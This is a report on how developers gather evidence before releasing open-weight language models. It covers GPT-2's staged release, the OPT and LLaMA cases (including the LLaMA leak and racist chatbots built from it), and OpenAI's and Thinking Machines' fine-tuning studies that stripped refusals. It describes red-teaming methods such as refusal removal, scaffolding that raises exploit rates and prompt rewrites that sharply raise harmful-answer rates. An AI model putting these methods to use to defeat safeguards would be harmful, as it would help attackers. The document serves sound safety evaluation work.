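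Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. In their cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws in one test. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone relying on the first result would have badly underestimated the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that a claim that a model can't do something is only as good as "the effort spent asking".

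The Bayesian example also shows that weak testing undermines reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Suppose the researchers detect 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms. A positive result still raises the developer's belief that the model is dangerous to 77%, compared with 87% under the better test. But a null result lowers it only to 21%, compared with 8%.

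David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, made a stronger version of this claim to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. He said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", and that no amount of investment is likely to change this soon. Zhang applies the remark to the release of open weights and cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that same month that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

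Krueger was talking about superintelligent systems that might escape human control, and the claim is too strong for misuse if "show" means anything less than "prove". A developer could reasonably act on a fall from 30% to 8%, even though it doesn't prove safety. Barnett and Thiergart also regard misuse as the easier case, because testers need to find only the abilities that human attackers could draw out of the model. They say a null result could be reassuring if the testers were better at finding these abilities than the attackers, which is more plausible when the attackers are amateurs than when they are states.

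Open release weakens that condition. Barnett and Thiergart note that once weights are public or leaked, attackers are on essentially the same footing as testers. Approved researchers might have a few months with the model and current scaffolding, but attackers can keep trying for years as tools improve. A null result from a skilled team is therefore decent evidence about what less skilled people could do soon after release, but much weaker evidence about anyone else or any later date.

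### Abilities that attackers leave unused

Positive results are also limited evidence of public misuse, because people don't exploit every weakness that somebody finds. In software security, for example, Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, cites figures from the security company VulnCheck that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck's own analysis, Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to about 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

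The percentage fell even though attackers were about as active as before. According to Garrity, they exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, while the number of published flaws grew sharply. A plausible explanation is that attackers already had more flaws than they had time or interest to exploit. They did not favor flaws found with the help of AI, having exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%.

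The 1.4% is one count divided by another from the same six months, and it does not track individual flaws over time. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so the final share for these flaws could be higher, and some exploitation never becomes known. A dangerous ability in a model also differs from a software flaw, because the developer can't patch it after an open release and it may be useful against thousands of victims. The 1.4% is not an estimate of the share of people who will attempt misuse, but it is evidence that nearly everyone who could exploit a real, public weakness can still ignore it.

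Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, suggest that criminals might adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them get past defences. Language models that write phishing emails appeared to do all four. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch. Another group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails had probably not been holding criminals back. They allow that adoption may simply be gradual, and models have become far more capable since, so the 2023 figures are better evidence of a delay than of lasting safety.

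When a developer estimates how often a capability test will raise a false alarm, it should count models that have a dangerous ability nobody would bother to use. In the Bayesian example, a positive result for such a model is a false alarm because its release would not lead to serious misuse. If these models increased the false alarm rate from 5% to 40%, a positive result would raise the developer's belief that release would bring serious misuse from 30% to only 46%. For ordinary crime, where widespread use causes most of the damage, the developer can therefore discount a positive result substantially. The lower figure is much less reassuring where a single success could kill thousands of people.

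### Can a small sample be extrapolated?

Forecasters often predict events too rare to appear in their data. Engineers, for example, design dams for floods larger than any on record by studying how the size of past floods varies. If language models behave as regularly as floods do, prompts from a few hundred researchers might be enough to forecast what would happen with millions of users.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) showed that rare behaviors can be forecast from small tests. The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses on one try might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A small test would probably miss this, but someone who sent the prompt 10,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

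Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. They estimate *p* for every prompt in a small test set and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the probabilities close to zero. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

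To test the method on misuse, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking in some way for instructions. They made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is impressive for a behaviour that may never have appeared in the test, although a factor of ten is a wide margin.

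However, the 900 prompts and the 90,000 came from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in the test and after release follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of prompt is equally common in both. They say that they did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. Members of the public differ from vetted researchers in what they want and how long they keep trying. Some will also fine-tune the weights, and then the elicitation probabilities measured on the original model no longer apply.

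Fairly small changes in prompts can have large effects. In an experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a model produced 25 rewrites of harmful prompts without changing their meaning. Some rewrites shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, more than the typical error in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models would give extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and they caution against reading such figures as estimates of what will happen in real use.

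Extrapolation is more accurate when the users stay the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in real conversations that ChatGPT users had held with earlier models. They used these replies to predict how often the new model would produce banned content, deceive users or otherwise misbehave. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later observed, although the worst for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the predictions for that model were no better than assuming the rates would stay the same, but they were usually better where a rate changed by half or more.

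Changes in what users wrote between releases caused little of the error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. This is good evidence that last year's ChatGPT users can stand in for this year's, but not that university researchers can stand in for fraudsters. A developer that gives out weights in a research-only stage also has no recorded conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still informative predictions, which could help such a developer with predictions about ordinary users. People who download weights to avoid being watched are unlikely to be well represented in such a collection.

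Statisticians can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the people it under-represents. If one in a thousand of the researchers' prompts resembled a fraudster's, and the developer knew that one in ten of the public's would, it could count each such prompt from a researcher about a hundred times. But the developer rarely knows the public share, and weighting can't help if no researcher writes anything like a fraudster's prompt.

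Researchers can fill part of that gap by writing the prompts they think a fraudster would write and applying the method of Jones and colleagues to them. The forecast would describe how often the model helps an imagined fraudster, which is useful evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer would still need another way to estimate how many real fraudsters there will be and whether they will ask for the same things.

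## What past research-only releases found

In 2019, before publishing the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI tried to learn what malicious people would do with the model. Four groups of outside researchers studied the larger versions, while OpenAI watched public forums for signs that people were misusing the smaller ones, which anyone could download. OpenAI published the results of both efforts. Meta has published much less about its research-only releases of OPT-175B and LLaMA, and LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after Meta began taking applications.

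### How OpenAI released GPT-2

GPT-2 came in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. That is small today, but the model wrote more coherent text than earlier systems. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse, so it published the smallest model first and the others over the following nine months.

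| Month in 2019 | Model released to everyone (parameters) | Models still restricted |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | None |

In May, OpenAI announced that it was partnering with outside researchers. Some partners received a model under the legal agreement, some used a secure interface that let them generate text without holding the weights, and some may have done both. In August, OpenAI said it expected to release the largest model in a few months, but malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings could change this plan. Few developers have said in advance what evidence might stop a release.

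The final report by Solaiman and colleagues includes detailed results from two of the four partners, Cornell and Middlebury. It describes Oregon's project on bias and Texas's project on detecting the model's text as work in progress.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first experiments, a person picked the better stories, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one group of readers, 72% judged the selected stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model in August, it said that this result and another team's research on machine-written propaganda made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

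Kreps and McCain then ran a test without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest models, each continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

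The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The 355-million-parameter model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. In November, OpenAI said that the scores made it "more inclined to release" the largest model, because people found its text only slightly more credible than that of a model that was already public.

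That argument about marginal risk is sensible, but 200 people per model were too few to show that the gap was small. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become statistically significant with more respondents. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.20 to 0.58. The top of that range is nearly as large as the 0.65-point improvement from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million-parameter one. Under the same assumption, a survey would need about 1,700 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.19.

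Average scores may also understate the largest model's advantage for a propagandist, who can generate hundreds of stories and publish only the best. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the largest model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest. This difference could easily be due to chance, but Kreps and McCain saw the same pattern elsewhere in the scores and concluded that the largest model's advantage came mainly from its best stories.

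The readers' comments were less reassuring than the scores. Many readers couldn't follow the logic of the story they read, and some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. Readers who noticed factual mistakes often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. The readers were better educated than the US population, so Kreps and McCain thought the survey might underestimate how credible the public would find the stories.

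This survey produced the partner finding that OpenAI cited most directly in favour of release, but it did not require anyone outside the company to have the weights. OpenAI generated the stories itself, and the researchers needed only the text.

### Whether extremists could adapt the model

The Middlebury researchers needed to alter GPT-2, so they fine-tuned four versions to imitate white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. They generated roughly 50 long passages from each version, along with some shorter samples, and checked whether the passages kept to the intended ideology.

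Since nobody had a reliable way to score ideology, the researchers used two indirect measures. They identified the words that most distinguished each version's output, and they used software to sort the passages into topics without labels showing which version had produced them. Each version had picked up the vocabulary of its source texts, and the passages mostly separated by ideology, but in one of the analyses white supremacism did not emerge as a clear, separate topic.

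The imitation was sometimes inaccurate. One passage from the white supremacist version attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual target, Islam. The researchers traced this to a manifesto whose author presents arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. The model had apparently reproduced the arguments without the rebuttal.

The team also tried to detect the propaganda with Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can both write fake news and identify machine-written text. Grover was much worse at recognising text from the fine-tuned versions than from the original GPT-2. But it labelled almost no human writing as machine-made, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an analyst would have reason to be suspicious. The researchers called these results initial and the sample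 small.

The work is evidence that researchers who knew how to fine-tune a model could make GPT-2 produce ideologically consistent propaganda. OpenAI summarised it more broadly, as showing that extremist groups can misuse GPT-2, but the experiment did not test whether extremists had the skill to do the same or whether the propaganda would persuade anyone. The team planned to ask experts on extremism and ordinary readers to tell real texts from fake ones, but had not done so when OpenAI published its report.

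### What OpenAI saw on public forums

OpenAI separately looked for misuse by real people, and divided potential threat actors into three tiers. People in the lowest tier have few skills or resources and may be ideologically motivated or just curious. Those in the middle tier can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for posting spam. The highest tier consists of advanced persistent threats, which are highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims. Some of these groups work for governments.

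The company's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a small number who announced explicit plans, but they found no direct misuse and no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the model's launch had prompted most of the interest.

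Some programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues noted that malicious groups also organise on these platforms and could adapt such tools, but judged the immediate risk to be minimal. By November, OpenAI had still found nobody writing code or instructions to carry out the spam and phishing that people had discussed.

This evidence came from watching the public at a time when anyone could download the smaller models, and none of it came from the partners' use of the model. Some of the people OpenAI was worried about were on the forums, but they didn't have the largest model, and the partners who could study it had no intention of misusing it.

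The Cornell survey partly connects these two bodies of evidence. If the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was only slightly more convincing than the next largest, with 774 million, then the public's use of the smaller model was a fair guide to how it would use the larger one. A developer today could copy this design by publishing a weaker model, having researchers measure how much more the stronger one can do, and watching how people use the weaker one in the meantime. In OpenAI's case the comparison was weak because the survey was small and the 774-million-parameter model had been public for less than three months.

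The monitoring could also detect only people who discussed their plans where OpenAI was looking. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that sophisticated criminals or states might be working on misuse undetected, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The absence of misuse on forums was therefore moderately good evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about the most sophisticated actors.

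### Whether the evidence changed OpenAI's decision

OpenAI released the largest model in November, as it had said in August it expected to. The evidence seems to have made the company more comfortable with its plan without changing it. Cornell's scores and the quiet forums favoured release. Middlebury's demonstration was a reason against release, and OpenAI reported the demonstration prominently but went ahead. The company never said how alarming a partner's finding would have to be to stop the release, so it is hard to know whether any realistic result would have.

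OpenAI had other reasons to release the largest model. It had seen people use the smaller models for helpful purposes, such as completing code and correcting grammar, and it wanted others to study how to detect the largest model's text. OpenAI's own detector identified that text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

Keeping the weights private would also have achieved less in November than in February. Solaiman and colleagues argued that OpenAI had already described the model, so motivated people could build their own version whatever the company decided. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was continuing with its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

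Interviews with OpenAI staff suggest that, from the start, the company withheld GPT-2 partly to set an example. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, quotes a senior member of the company who said that it withheld the model both because of possible malicious use and as a symbolic step. Staff wanted to change how the field published its work before models became more dangerous. The same person recalled a colleague warning in April 2019 that OpenAI was "nowhere near where we need to be" in the amount of research it had to support good release decisions.

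### What happened after the full release

OpenAI returned to the question in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, about six months after it made the full GPT-2 available for anyone to download. The company was still monitoring forums and chat groups whose members often discussed disinformation, malware and computer fraud. Since the initial burst of discussion in spring 2019, it had found fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments. Talk of misuse tended to accompany media coverage of language models.

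This time OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed and other advanced groups, whose activity it could not easily see itself. The analysts had seen no change since GPT-2's release in operations that might benefit from a language model. They thought such groups might not find the models worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models produced significantly better text than existing methods, and techniques for controlling their output were still at an early stage.

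Of the releases in this record, the paper comes closest to testing a forecast. OpenAI had expected little immediate misuse from less skilled actors, and six months after the full release it had found none. But it checked the forecast largely with the method that had produced it, so it could have missed in 2020 any misuse that hadn't shown up on the forums in 2019. The finding also applied only to models of that quality. The paper warned that significant improvements in reliability could change the assessment, and OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could watch what users did.

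### Researchers who could not get GPT-2

OpenAI had few partners, which limited what it could learn. Shevlane notes that other researchers had to wait for the public releases, and some built their own models instead.

The team behind Grover was one of these. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered the group a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest GPT-2 model, without the weights. The team could not have changed how this version selected each word from the likely candidates. It wanted to use a different selection method because that would make the text harder to detect, which a careful propagandist would also want. The team decided that it couldn't do its research on those terms and built Grover.

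Two graduate students at Brown University had also wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access. They reproduced a similar model and published it. Shevlane sees a direct link between OpenAI's limits on researchers and these substitutes, which partly undermined the staged release.

The Grover team also held back the larger versions of its model at first, gave some researchers early access and analysed how malicious users might behave. Solaiman and colleagues mention no findings about misuse from those early users. The Grover team based its case for release on its own tests, in which the largest Grover model identified text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. It concluded that publishing a model that can write fake news also helps people defend against fake news.

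Middlebury's results weaken that argument, since Grover performed much worse on text from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and a propagandist would probably fine-tune the model. The Grover team had warned that the detector might struggle with unfamiliar models, though it improved quickly after seeing a few examples of their output. The Middlebury team's work is a good example of how vetted researchers can find a weakness in a proposed defence by thinking about what an adversary would do.

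Admitting more researchers would have produced more findings of this kind, but Solaiman and colleagues warned that each additional partner made it more likely that a model would get out early through hacking or a leak. They also found that each agreement required detailed negotiation, and suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. Meta later gave its models to far more people.

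### OPT-175B: hundreds of users and no findings on misuse

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, May 2022) described a family of Meta language models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Meta let anyone download the models up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest on request. OpenAI had similarly made smaller versions of GPT-2 public while researchers studied the largest. However, Meta does not appear to have published any monitoring of how the public used the smaller OPT models.

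Meta presented the release of OPT-175B mainly as a way to let more people study large models, since only a few well-funded laboratories had full access to one. Its paper says that the research community as a whole should define terms such as risk and harm, and can do so only if models are available for study. The paper does not describe access to the model as a trial for deciding whether to publish the weights more widely.

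The company did test the model for bias and toxicity before release. One test measures how often a model favours a sentence that expresses a stereotype over a paired sentence that does not. OPT-175B scored 69.5 overall and GPT-3 scored 67.2, with a higher score meaning more bias. In another test, OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. Both results are useful to someone building a product, but they describe the model's default behaviour and reveal little about what a malicious person could do with it.

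In July 2022, Meta highlighted applications in protein design, quantum physics and translation. It does not seem to have published any findings from its hundreds of approved users about real misuse or tests for misuse. Because the licence required no reports, the lack of published findings is almost no evidence about the model's dangers. The users may have found nothing, kept their findings to themselves or, most likely, been working on something else.

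### LLaMA: a research-only stage that lasted a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to the same kinds of applicant as for OPT-175B, again under a non-commercial licence. It hoped researchers would find ways to reduce bias, toxic comments and false information.

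A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for far-right and offensive content. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. If so, OPT-175B had not leaked by then, although hundreds of institutions had access to it. Its size may be part of the reason, since running it took far more computing power than most people had at home. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one programmer soon had the smaller 13-billion-parameter LLaMA running on a laptop.

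Meta asked websites to remove the files, saying that publishing them infringed its copyright. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company said the leak would not end its open research. In July, Meta launched a successor, Llama 2, and offered its weights for commercial use as well as research.

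The first reports of misuse came from journalists and people who watched online forums. In March, Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* described BasedGPT, a chatbot that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega had built with LLaMA and put on Discord. More than 350 people had joined its discussion group. The bot defended the use of a racial slur and ranked ethnic groups when a user asked it to. It was also barely coherent, and when asked who won the Second World War, it gave a meaningless number.

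Published accounts disagree about where Ortega got the weights. Vice reported that the bot used the leaked copy, whereas *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega called the download legitimate. Meta told Vice only that it investigates suspected violations of its research licence. If Ortega was an approved user, the vetting or the licence failed during the research-only stage; if not, the bot was a consequence of the leak. In either case, the public learned about the bot from a reporter who had tried it, not from anything a researcher had submitted to Meta.

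*'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) gave a broader account of what happened on 4chan. Users shared guides to setting up the model, and within two weeks of the leak some had adapted it to produce antisemitic claims. Others made chatbots that acted out hostile stereotypes of, for example, a Black woman and a young left-wing activist, or used the model to write graphically violent stories. Siegel relied on users' posts and screenshots, which are good evidence that some people wanted to use the model this way and succeeded, but don't show how many did or whether anyone became more extreme as a result.

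Some of the same users created these characters with Character.AI, a chatbot service that runs on its owner's servers. For that kind of misuse, the leaked weights may have added little to what people could already do. The weights probably mattered more for content that a hosted service would block.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking the company to explain itself (U.S. Senate, 2023). They said that Meta appeared to have failed to conduct "any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release". They pointed out that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT would refuse.

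The senators' examples of harm that had already occurred were mild. One was people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Another was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers, which were a fault in the chatbot, not deliberate misuse. Three months after the leak, the two senators, who were trying to show that LLaMA was dangerous, had found real misuse but no serious crime. That is slightly reassuring, although fraud can take much longer to come to light and victims may never learn which model a criminal used.

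The senators also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and what it had done to track LLaMA's use, including in fraud and spam on its own platforms. A developer would need the same information to learn anything from a research-only stage. Meta's announcement included none of it, and the company does not appear to have published any findings about misuse from its approved researchers.

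### What a leak does to the experiment

A research-only stage works as an experiment only if the developer knows who has the model, and after a leak it no longer does. When a harmful chatbot appears, the developer may be unable to tell whether an approved researcher or a stranger made it, as in Ortega's case. It also can't work out how common misuse is, because nobody knows how many people have copies. Ten hateful chatbots would be much more alarming if 1,000 people had the weights than if a million did.

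After a leak, findings can also no longer affect the decision to release the weights. Researchers who received LLaMA on the first day had about a week before it was effectively public. Even a small study takes longer than that to design, run and report. Researchers could still discover dangers after the leak and help people defend against them, but Meta could no longer respond by keeping the weights private.

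The people who download a leaked model aren't a representative sample of the public either. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*) that LLaMA was now "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out", while remaining relatively closed to everyone else. Using the leaked copy could infringe Meta's copyright, which gave careful researchers a reason to avoid it. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Early users of a leaked model therefore likely include an unusually large share of people who don't mind breaking rules, along with many hobbyists who want to try it. A developer that used their misuse rate to forecast misuse of an open release would probably overestimate it.

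Even so, the leak provided a kind of direct evidence that OPT-175B's approved users had not. Within two weeks, people with no connection to Meta had the restricted model working, had taught one another to run it and had used it to produce racist abuse. Meta might not have learned this if the person who took the weights had shared them privately instead of posting a link on 4chan. OpenAI had obtained similar evidence about GPT-2 at much lower risk by publishing weaker models and watching what people did with them.

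## Tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold

Vetted researchers who have a model's weights can test what the model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack and roughly what an attack would cost, though they can't observe misuse by the public. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both published such tests for models they released openly, and these are good examples of the evidence a research-only stage could produce.

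### What weights add to hosted access

In capability probing, testers give a model tasks and score its answers. They usually use harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A model that refuses scores zero even if it could have answered correctly, so testers also need a version that doesn't refuse. Expert red-teaming is less structured. Specialists act as adversaries and look for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards that existing tests don't cover, and what they find depends on their skill and time. In a fine-tuning study, researchers train the model further and repeat the tests to learn what an adversary could make it do and how much that would cost.

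Researchers can sometimes probe a model's capabilities and red-team it without its weights, provided the developer switches off the safeguards for them. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes one such case. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, several versions of a model whose weights it keeps private. One had no biological safeguards, and another lacked only the filters around the model. SecureBio found that an early version without filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The whole exercise took less than three weeks.

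Outside testers without weights still depend on how someone else runs the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the agencies ran only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its ability relied on a single test, which widened the margin of error. Testers with the weights and enough hardware could have hosted the model themselves and run all the tests.

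Access to weights helps most in studies of fine-tuning. Some companies offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says it captures most of the benefits of openness while allowing the company to monitor customers and cut them off. Researchers could use a hosted service to study many of the changes an adversary might make, but only those the service allows. With the weights, they can alter or examine any part of the model. Thinking Machines compares this to crash-testing cars, and points out that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly.

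### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled and well-funded adversary could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but an adversary can modify it.

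The adversary in the study understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend more than a million dollars on computing. It couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI staff acted as this adversary, using the company's training system. They made a version that almost never refused requests and kept its scores on general tests. They also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, with tools such as a web browser.

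For comparison, they tested three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, an OpenAI model available only on the company's servers. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High as well.

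| Biology test | What the model had to do | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of 20%, below o3, about level with the other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
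| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Below the expert baseline of 54% and below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves | Below o3, significantly above the other open models |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored higher than the experts. Testing only the released version would have shown how the model behaves by default but nothing about its knowledge.

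SecureBio and OpenAI ran four more biology tests together. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, so the comparison with the other open models was uneven. With the same fine-tuning, those models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss's lead would have been smaller. For a decision about marginal risk, this error is cautious, because it overstates what gpt-oss adds to what adversaries already had.

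For the hacking tests, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its scores rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and every model failed every time without hints.

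Wallace and colleagues gave a plausible explanation for why the extra training helped so little with hacking. In biology, most of the gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. It usually failed because it was bad at long tasks in general. It managed its time poorly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

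An attacker could also keep trying. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, because each failure uses only computing time. On a company's live network, each failure might alert the defenders. The same score therefore implies different risks depending on the attacker, and the test can't show which kind of attacker will use the model.

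These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The company had a named threshold to compare the results with, which it did not have when it released GPT-2, although people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help.

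### Refusal-free versions of Inkling

Thinking Machines followed a similar process for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open models it released in 2026. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add risk beyond that of open models already available to download. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

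The company's internal tests measured what the models knew about hacking and about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The tests also included direct requests for harmful content, some in tasks where the models used tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would appear very safe. In all these tests, the two models performed much like other open models.

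Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about self-harm. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the models themselves. None of them found an ability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had. The Handshake AI and Apollo Research tests concern risks other than deliberate misuse.

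Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking. It reports that these versions gave no new uplift (extra help towards causing harm) and remained comparable to existing open models. This is useful evidence about what would happen if someone removed the refusals, which the company assumes is possible.

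Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. An adversary with good data might train Inkling to improve in those areas too. Thinking Machines also reports its results without scores or margins of error, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was. No people took part in the study, so it could measure only the model's own performance, and "uplift" is a generous term for the result.

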